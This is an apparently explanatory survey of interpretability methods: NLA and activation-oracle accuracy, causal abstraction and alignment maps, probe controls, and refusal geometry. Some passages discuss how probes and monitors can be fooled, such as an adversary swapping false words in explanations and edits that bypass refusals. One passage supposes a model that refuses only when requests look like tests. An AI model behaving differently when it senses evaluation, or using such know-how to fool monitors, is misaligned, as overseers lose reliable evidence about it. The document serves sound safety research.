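Flow-NLA reduces unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points with little loss of useful information, though predictions of Apertus's responses got somewhat worse. Well over half the claims still lack support. The method mostly prevents the increase in unsupported claims that standard training causes, so the errors present after the warm start largely remain. Lek and colleagues also relied on automated judges, and they caution that their new reward does not guarantee true explanations.

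Dingeto's proposal, called RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During the model's own training, linear classifiers read one of its layers and predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. The training loss becomes

total loss = next-word prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. This encourages the model to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

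Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with 64 chosen words. Newly trained probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Any harm to next-word prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. When explanations from a new NLA for the model included a claim that a word was present, the claim was correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The explanations still conveyed much less information than the probes could detect.

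Checking the NLA's claims with a probe therefore works better than trusting its explanations. The probe's AUROC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These replacements lowered the score about 87% less than a false word normally would. With RECAP, the probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, but without RECAP it did no better than chance.

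These guarantees cover only the chosen words. On other words, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers remain in place. To train the classifiers, a developer must already know the correct answers, which is easy for words in a text and much harder for a hidden objective. Even when a fact is readable, the model may not use it. Altering the activations at the layer RECAP trained barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

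### The wording of questions to activation oracles

How often an activation oracle is wrong also depends on how the researcher phrases the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tried three questions on the same 16 sets of activations, each covering a passage in which the model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", seven times when asked "What is the model recommending?", and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" Even the best result is not very impressive, because that question offers only two answers and random guessing would get at least 11 right about one time in ten. A negative answer from an oracle therefore means little unless the same wording has worked on cases with known answers.

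Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found smaller shifts, of about 10 percentage points in either direction, when they reworded questions to oracles they had trained. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA, because the oracle can base a plausible explanation on the question.

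Oracles also don't indicate how certain they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy of sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree. This should remove random errors, but not wrong guesses that the oracle repeats every time.

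In an informal test, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3 8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. Their oracle flagged three statements as uncertain, and two of those were errors. Asking Qwen3 8B follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well.

### Whose knowledge an answer reflects

Even a correct answer may come from the oracle's own knowledge or from text it has reconstructed from the activations. Li and colleagues tested how useful reconstructed text could be by training a model on 8.8 million passages to recover the original text from activations. They gave the recovered text, which was often imperfect, to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B and asked it the same factual questions they had asked a LatentQA-style reader. Across six kinds of question, both were right about 64% of the time, so the reader's success on these questions is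 not evidence that it found anything beyond the text.

Using a reader from a different model family would make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects, but such readers do not yet work well. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0% and 20%, depending on the kind of question, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama read its own.

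Another option is to keep the text the same and vary only what the model knows. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this with models that each have a secret word. It asks every model for a hint but forces them all to give the same neutral reply. The reply contains no clue, so an oracle can identify the secret word only from the activations.

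## Could a flexible enough method find any explanation in any network?

In theory, researchers can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the same task, if they may use any invertible map to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. A perfect match is then no evidence about how the network works. In practice, they have to learn the map from data, which rules out some false explanations but not all. Mathematicians can prove which false explanations a flexible method can produce because there is an exact definition of when an algorithm explains a network correctly. There is no agreed definition of a correct verbal explanation, which is partly why verbal explanations are hard to judge.

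### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network receives four objects, a, b, c and d, and has to output whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether a equals b, calls the result p, does the same for c and d to get q, and then checks whether p equals q.

A network that always answers correctly might still use a different algorithm, such as storing only the object a and doing everything else in one final step. Both algorithms give the same answer to every question, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them, but copying an intermediate value from one run into another can. Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C) and the source input is (A, D, E, F). In the base run, p is true and q is false, so the answer is no. In the source run, p is false. Copying this p into the base run makes p and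 q both false, which changes the answer to yes. In the other algorithm, the matching step is to copy the stored object a. Since a is A in both runs, the answer stays no.

To test the network, researchers make the same swap in its activations. They choose the part of an activation that supposedly holds p, record it during the source run, copy it into the base run, and run the remaining layers. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

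*Causal abstraction* is the claim that a network implements an algorithm because interventions on the two have matching effects. For every allowed swap, it requires that

translation of (network after the swap) = algorithm after (translation of the swap)

The function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables is called an *alignment map* (unrelated to AI alignment). This map can be simple. If the objects are numbers, one neuron could compute max(0, a − b) and another max(0, b − a). Both are zero exactly when a equals b, so these two neurons hold p, and swapping p means copying their values. Trained networks are rarely this simple, and often spread a variable over many neurons.

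### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of a network that fails the test only because the researcher looked at individual neurons. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y and h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

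and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying x from the source should change the base answer to yes. But copying h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still answers no.

The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the hidden values become (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, so the network outputs yes. The network stores x separately, along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single neuron.

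*Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and assigns a block of the rotated coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. An optimiser then adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers after many swaps agree with the algorithm's. A rotation is a linear map, so each variable occupies a flat subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues noted that invertible nonlinear maps would also fit their definition but be harder to implement efficiently. The usual version is still linear, and Feucht and colleagues define it that way in their study of calendar arithmetic.

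Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the equality task and compared three algorithms that solve it. The table gives the accuracy of the best rotation from three runs, at one of the block sizes they tried.

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, p and q | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only, p | 90% | 56% | 50% |
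| First object, a | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These numbers suggest that the network computes both equalities by its first layer, does not keep the first object as a separate variable, and later combines the equalities into an answer. A search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached only 60% for the two equalities.

The researchers also ran the method on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. So even a rotation can produce some agreement with an algorithm that the network doesn't use, if it has a large enough random hidden layer to search.

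### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if any invertible map can take the place of the rotation. The swap then has the same form as Kim's steering method of mapping, editing and mapping back. They proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, with 100% accuracy, under five assumptions:

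- The possible inputs could all be put in one list, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never completely loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
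- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail in a language model with a very large vocabulary, because there may be tokens it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the map gives input X the code (0.1, 0.1) and input Y the code (0.2, 0.2), where the first coordinate stands for p and the second is spare. Every input has its own number, so either coordinate is enough to identify the input and work out p or anything else about it.

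Swapping p from Y into X gives (0.2, 0.1), a code that belongs to no input. The map has to turn this code back into an activation before the run can continue, but since no input produces the code, the choice of activation is open. The code also shows which two inputs were combined, and this determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. If that answer is yes, the map can assign the code to any unused activation for which the network's answer is also yes. The third assumption guarantees that at least one such activation exists. Tiny changes to that activation leave the network's answer the same, so there are infinitely many, enough for every mixed code to have its own.

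With 1,000 inputs and two coordinates, there would be 999,000 mixed codes, and the map would assign each one to an activation that gives the required answer. The match is perfect because the algorithm's answers are built into the map, regardless of how the network normally computes its answers.

A rotation has much less freedom. For 16 neurons, it has 120 adjustable numbers, and the same numbers determine the result of every swap, so the results can't be set separately.

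The theorem alone might not worry a practical researcher much. Its proof assumes infinitely precise activations, but a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, too few for one coordinate to identify every text. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting.

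### What learned maps can do

Their experiments are more troubling, because the maps were ordinary neural networks, invertible by design, that learned from examples and were then tested on new ones. On the equality task, rotations gave much the same pattern as in the table. With the nonlinear maps, the algorithms based on p and q, or on p alone, scored close to 100% at all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network computes the equalities disappeared. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% in the best of five runs.

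The same problem appeared in language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name, B, if the order is ABAB and the first name, A, if it is ABBA. Swapping this variable between sentences with different orders should change which name the model gives.

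Only the two larger models learned the task. But with nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly. The two small models still couldn't do the task after training, yet the algorithm matched them too, though less well.

A network can match an algorithm for a task the network can't do because the score covers only runs with a swap. An untrained model completes ordinary sentences wrongly, but this doesn't lower its score. After a swap, the map can give the model an activation that happens to produce the right name. Researchers can reject these cases by also requiring correct answers without a swap, which is in effect the fifth assumption. That check doesn't rule out a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

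Sutter and colleagues tested this harder case on networks where they knew the right explanation. The task was to compute

(u and v) or (v and w)

where u, v and w each record whether two objects are equal. This always gives the same answer as "v and (u or w)", so there are two natural algorithms with different intermediate variables. They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, by making swaps during training and rewarding the predicted answers. With a linear map, the right algorithm scored about 100% in both networks at the layer where they had planted it, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With a nonlinear map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in both networks.

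This is the strongest evidence against flexible maps, because both networks solve the task and we know which explanation is false. However, the comparison favours linear maps, because the training placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map can find it. Linear maps might do worse on a network that stored its variables along curves. Linear maps also gave the false algorithms scores of 65% to 75%, which are well above chance and may look like partial support for explanations that are wrong.

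### The algorithm that didn't fit

One result seems to contradict the theorem. On the equality task, the algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. To see whether the network had lost information about the first object, Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs. They found no two with the same activations, so in principle the first object could still be recovered.

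But inputs with the same values of p and q had become hard to distinguish. At the third layer, the closest such pairs were about 0.0003 apart, whereas the closest pairs with different values were about 0.015 apart. When the map was trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, but when it was trained on the full 1.28 million, it couldn't exceed 55% on its training data. The map probably lacked the capacity to learn the enormous lookup table that the proof requires.

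So a limited nonlinear map can still reject some explanations. In this case, the rejection occurs because the network has nearly discarded the first object's identity while keeping the equalities easy to read.

A low score can also mean that the search failed. Sutter and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment on five versions of the largest Pythia model, trained from different random starting points. In one version, they found no match with the nonlinear map, although the model had learned the task. They suspect the map was poorly trained. Some maps made almost no progress for thousands of training steps and then improved suddenly, so a researcher who stopped early would have rejected the explanation.

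### Does it help to test on new inputs?

If a flexible map succeeds by memorising, it should fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. In the main name-completion experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still matched perfectly, and a linear map also did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

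The equality task shows why such a test is not always enough. Its objects are lists of random numbers, so practically every test input contained objects absent from the map's training data, yet the map still scored above 80% on random networks. It had evidently learned something more general than a list of answers. It may have learned to compare the objects itself. A random network preserves the information about its input, so a flexible map could compute whether a equals b from the activations, and then produce an activation that leads to the required answer. Good results on new inputs would then show that the map had learned a general rule, but not that the network uses it.

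Nonlinear probes have the same problem. Intervening on the network was meant to solve it, but a learned map used for the intervention can also do part of the computation.

### Limiting the map

In reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that every network implements every algorithm if any map is allowed. They conclude that a claim about what a network computes makes sense only relative to a set of permitted maps. Philosophers had a similar debate decades ago, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation would make it trivial for a physical system to compute something. Many philosophers expected to solve this problem by also requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any map is allowed.

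It is hard to say where the limit should be. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes p and also computes the final answer, r, directly from all four objects, without computing q as a separate step. But r is true exactly when p equals q, so anyone can recover q by checking whether p equals r. This translation from (p, r) to (p, q) is invertible and very simple, and under it the circuit matches the algorithm that computes both equalities. To imitate a change in p, though, a researcher has to change the rule that computes r as well as set the value of p. Whether this circuit implements the algorithm is debatable, for reasons unrelated to lookup tables or overfitting.

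Researchers most often limit the method to linear maps, partly because later layers can easily use whatever a linear map can read. Geiger, Harding and Icard also knew of no case where anyone had shown that a variable in a pretrained language model was represented nonlinearly and had a causal role. (They count circles and other flat subspaces with several dimensions as linear.) But a linear limit would miss the onion codes in small recurrent networks, where linear edits failed. A method that assumes linear storage also can't test that assumption. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a linear map may miss variables the network represents, while an unrestricted map can appear to find variables even when the network doesn't represent them.

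Another option is to limit which algorithms are tested instead of limiting the maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction* proposes testing only variables that linguists already have reason to believe in, such as the rules that determine which vowels can occur together in a word. This would reduce chance matches, but a flexible map could still match a well-motivated algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. This approach would also be hard to apply to deception or hidden objectives, where there is no comparable theory of which variables to expect.

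### Charging for complexity

Researchers can report how complex a map has to be for the match to succeed, instead of setting a fixed limit. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training, including before the model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. The simplest map that works is therefore much more informative than the score of the most powerful one.

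However, there is no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. If one algorithm scores 90% with a linear map and another scores 99% with a two-layer map, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is the better explanation. An earlier dispute about flexible probes left the same question unsettled. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to treat the close relationship between the linear map's score and the model's own performance as support for the view that the model stores information linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

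A preference for simplicity should arguably apply to the algorithm as well. Suppose a network gets the equality task right except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as equal. An algorithm with this exception written into it would match the network perfectly, while the ordinary algorithm would score slightly lower. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the ordinary one may still be the better explanation. Only the ordinary algorithm lets us say that the network mistakes those two objects for each other, because the other algorithm includes the error as one of its rules.

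### More than one valid explanation

Even without a very flexible map, the same evidence can support several explanations. *small foundational puzzle for causal theories*, a forum post, describes a system with two inputs that always have the same value, though only the first affects the output. If researchers test only cases where the two are equal, an explanation in which the second input causes the output can pass equally well.

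Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a less artificial case in BERT, an older language model, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a linear map, they matched part of an activation perfectly to a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split this part almost perfectly into two pieces, one for the identity of each word. The activation seems to have stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The perfect match therefore didn't show that the model had already computed the relation.

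Some recent work accepts that the match is not unique and tries to describe all the alternatives. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignment maps can connect the same part of a network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from an explanation already known to hold and works out which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it. Researchers can use this to recognize when two maps differ only in ways that don't matter, but not to check whether the original explanation was right.

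*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should state exactly what they are trying to measure, which interventions they allow, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. This seems a reasonable minimum, and it matters in safety work. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a set of tests, and all those requests also look like tests. A variable for "this request is harmful" and a variable for "this is a test" would then have the same value on every prompt, so swaps between those prompts could support either explanation. The model should keep refusing after release if it is responding to harmfulness, but it may not if it is responding to signs of a test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need harmful requests that don't look like tests, or harmless ones that do.

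## Which tests separate real explanations from spurious ones?

No single test separates real explanations from spurious ones, because an explanation can go wrong in several ways and each test detects only some of them. A *spurious explanation* passes the test used to judge it without describing what the network does. Examples include the false claims that raise an NLA's reconstruction score and the wrong algorithms that flexible alignment maps match perfectly. Many of the useful checks repeat the analysis where it should fail, such as on random labels or an untrained network.

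### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can score well by learning the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They trained probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags.

For comparison they built a *control task*, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always have tag 12 and "ran" tag 31. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

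selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it to memorise. Dropout, a common restraint that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reduce this memorisation, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced it with almost no loss of accuracy.

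The large network also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large network picked up signs of a name and signs of a plural separately and combined them itself, much as the lie-detecting probe in the earlier example multiplied x by y.

Control tasks have their own problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that random tags don't behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence had suggested the opposite. This casts doubt on the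 assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

A control is most informative when it preserves the shortcut the researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were not relying on position alone.

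The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property in question. The probes that classified benchmark questions as tests, even in a deployment context, might well have been highly selective, because the format of a benchmark produces a real pattern in the activations.

### How much effort the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how hard a probe has to work. They imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs

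−log₂ p bits

Sending a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9, and about 3.3 bits at 0.1. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to learn it. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without any probe, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per label when there are 45 tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one, retraining on all the labels sent so far before each new batch. Later labels take fewer bits if the probe can learn a rule from a few examples than if it has to memorise each word.

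Voita and Titov tested this on the same tagging tasks. In ELMo's first set of word vectors, which ignore context, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Selectivity would therefore be negative, but encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones only 173. One layer later, accuracy was 91.9% on random tags and 97.5% on real ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits (515 kilobits compared with 96). They also tried ten probes of different sizes and designs on the first set of vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter code length with all ten.

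A short code shows that a label is easy to read from the activations, but a shortcut can also be easy to read. The information may still be present when the code is long. For example, small recurrent networks did contain onion representations, although only a specialised probe could decode them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly warns that restricting a probe's size or training data could make complex structure impossible to find.

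Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the probe that performs best, however complex it is, because a weaker probe gives a worse estimate of how much information the activations contain about a label. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no carries 1 bit of information. If a linear probe predicts it with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.6 bits on new examples, the activations must contain at least 0.4 bits about it. If a neural network probe lowers the loss to 0.1 bits, they must contain at least 0.9.

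This is the right approach for a developer who wants a monitor, since the goal is to catch deceptive replies, regardless of which part of the system detects them. It is less helpful for explaining a network. A network can't add information about its input, so by this measure the original text always does at least as well as the activations computed from it. To argue that the network has computed something, researchers need to show that its activations make the answer easier to obtain, which is what code length measures.

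### What an untrained network can do

Researchers can randomise the network instead of the labels, usually by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent.

A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang gave ELMo's basic word vectors to an untrained network and trained a linear probe on its output. The probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the second layer of the trained model. But its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer, so it probably relied more on recognising individual words. Similar accuracy on an untrained network is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that training added nothing.

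Sparse autoencoders can also look interpretable on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to autoencoders trained on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, then used its description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

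One possible reason is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying the structure. Suppose a word's vector is a sum of two meaningful directions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

This is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths, so a sparse autoencoder can find both directions. A description such as "activates on the word Paris" could then be accurate without revealing anything the network had learned.

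Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. They measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy increased in later layers of trained networks, as it should if features become more abstract, but not in those of random networks. They conclude that a high average score for the descriptions is weak evidence of success, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Getting better results than on a random network is not enough either, because a feature can depend on training and still play no part in the behaviour under study.

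### Shapes in a plot

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues concluded from plots that refusal is "inherently nonlinear". They ran six small chat models on harmful and harmless prompts, took the activations at the last token, and reduced them to a few dimensions with three methods. PCA is linear and keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours.

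They scored each plot by how well it separated the two groups:

score = (mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups) / √D

Here D is the number of dimensions in the plot, and the researchers first rescale each dimension. A score of 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. In all six models, t-SNE and UMAP gave better scores than PCA. For Qwen2 1.5B, the best scores at any layer were −0.44 with PCA, −0.71 with t-SNE and −0.89 with UMAP.

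But PCA can do badly even when a straight line separates the groups perfectly, because it ignores the labels. Suppose the activations for harmless prompts lie along a row from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), and those for harmful prompts lie along a row from (−10, 1) to (10, 1). Most of the variation is horizontal, so a one-dimensional PCA plot keeps only the first coordinate and puts the groups on top of each other, with a score of about 0. A linear probe that uses the second coordinate makes no mistakes. If the points are closely spaced, each point's nearest neighbours are in its own row, so t-SNE and UMAP may well separate the groups. These nonlinear methods would then score higher than PCA even though the data has no curved structure.

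t-SNE and UMAP can also create shapes of their own. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities. Two points that are 10 units apart and two that are 100 apart may both have a probability close to zero, so the method has little reason to preserve the difference. UMAP does something similar with a network of links between near neighbours. A long, straight band of activations can therefore bend to fit the page, or split where there happen to be few examples. Both methods also tend to draw neighbours together and push other points apart, which improves the separation score. The smaller clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues saw within the harmful prompts may be real, but the plots can't establish that.

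The prompts were also a problem. The harmful ones came from a collection designed for attacking chat models and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups could also have differed in wording and format. The researchers sorted the prompts by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused them.

Supporting the claim would require comparing a linear and a nonlinear probe on the original activations, using similar prompts that the model did and didn't refuse. If the nonlinear probe were clearly better on new prompts, the next test would be whether a nonlinear edit controls refusal where the best linear edit fails. The paper reports neither test. Results from other studies are not encouraging for the claim. Billa found refused and answered requests almost perfectly separable along one direction in a small Llama model, and Kim's nonlinear edit bypassed refusals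 about as well as linear ones.

Refusal may still involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that affect refusal independently, each with a significantly larger effect than random vectors. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, although steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. These findings count against a single refusal direction, but an explanation that uses several directions is still linear.

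### Interventions that create their own effect

Plots can't show what a network uses, but interventions can mislead too, even without a flexible alignment map. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden values:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

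h₁ has no effect on the output, because its weight is 0. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then copies the hidden values from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The runs differ in h₁, but copying that difference along this direction changes h₂ as well. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention has used a difference that the network ignores to switch on a pathway that is normally inactive, so the direction only appears to store x.

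Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 by giving it sentences to complete like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions that seemed to encode the order of the names, one inside an MLP layer and one in the residual stream. The table shows how far copying each part moved the model's preference towards the wrong name. 0% means no change, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

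| Part copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on later computation. Removing it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's, so only the latter looks like a genuine representation. The search could find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one even with the MLP layer's weights replaced by random numbers.

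In an MLP layer, the output weights determine exactly what is disconnected, but this test is harder to apply elsewhere. Every part of the residual stream was connected to something later in the model, so Makelov and colleagues counted as connected only what three attention heads read. They knew which heads to choose because earlier researchers had traced this behaviour in detail.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject a correct explanation. The correct direction in the small network, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues copy along this shortened vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

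That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1, the length normally used when copying along a direction. With a vector of length 1, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes, but so does the misleading one. Because the network has only one output, removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. We therefore can't use this small network to determine whether the test works, although it illustrates how the problem arises.

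Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. Copying along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they consider the search a failure. They also note that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure gives about 50%, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so an effect too small to change the answer alone may still matter.

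Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because an inactive pathway is a fact about the network. That is fair, but such a pathway doesn't explain what the model does on ordinary prompts, which safety researchers usually want to know. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where copying the direction changed about 70% to 75% of answers. Researchers can reasonably require that kind of effect on new examples, and remove the disconnected part of the direction where they can identify it.

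### Reading the wrong property

A probe can pass the random-label and untrained-network tests by detecting a different property that occurs alongside the intended one. Suppose every lie in a training set comes from a prompt that asks the model to play a character, and no honest reply does. A probe that detects role-play will then identify every lie in that set correctly. If researchers add honest role-play replies and lies without role-play until half the lies and half the honest replies involve role-play, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

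Matched examples of this kind are probably the most useful check for safety probes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 groups of four prompts to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Each group includes a control prompt for each kind of refusal. If refused prompts looked alike only because of shared templates, the control pairs should look just as similar. The control pairs were more similar than the refused pairs at every layer, so shared templates could not explain a common refusal direction. Matching is limited because researchers can only match the features they have thought of.

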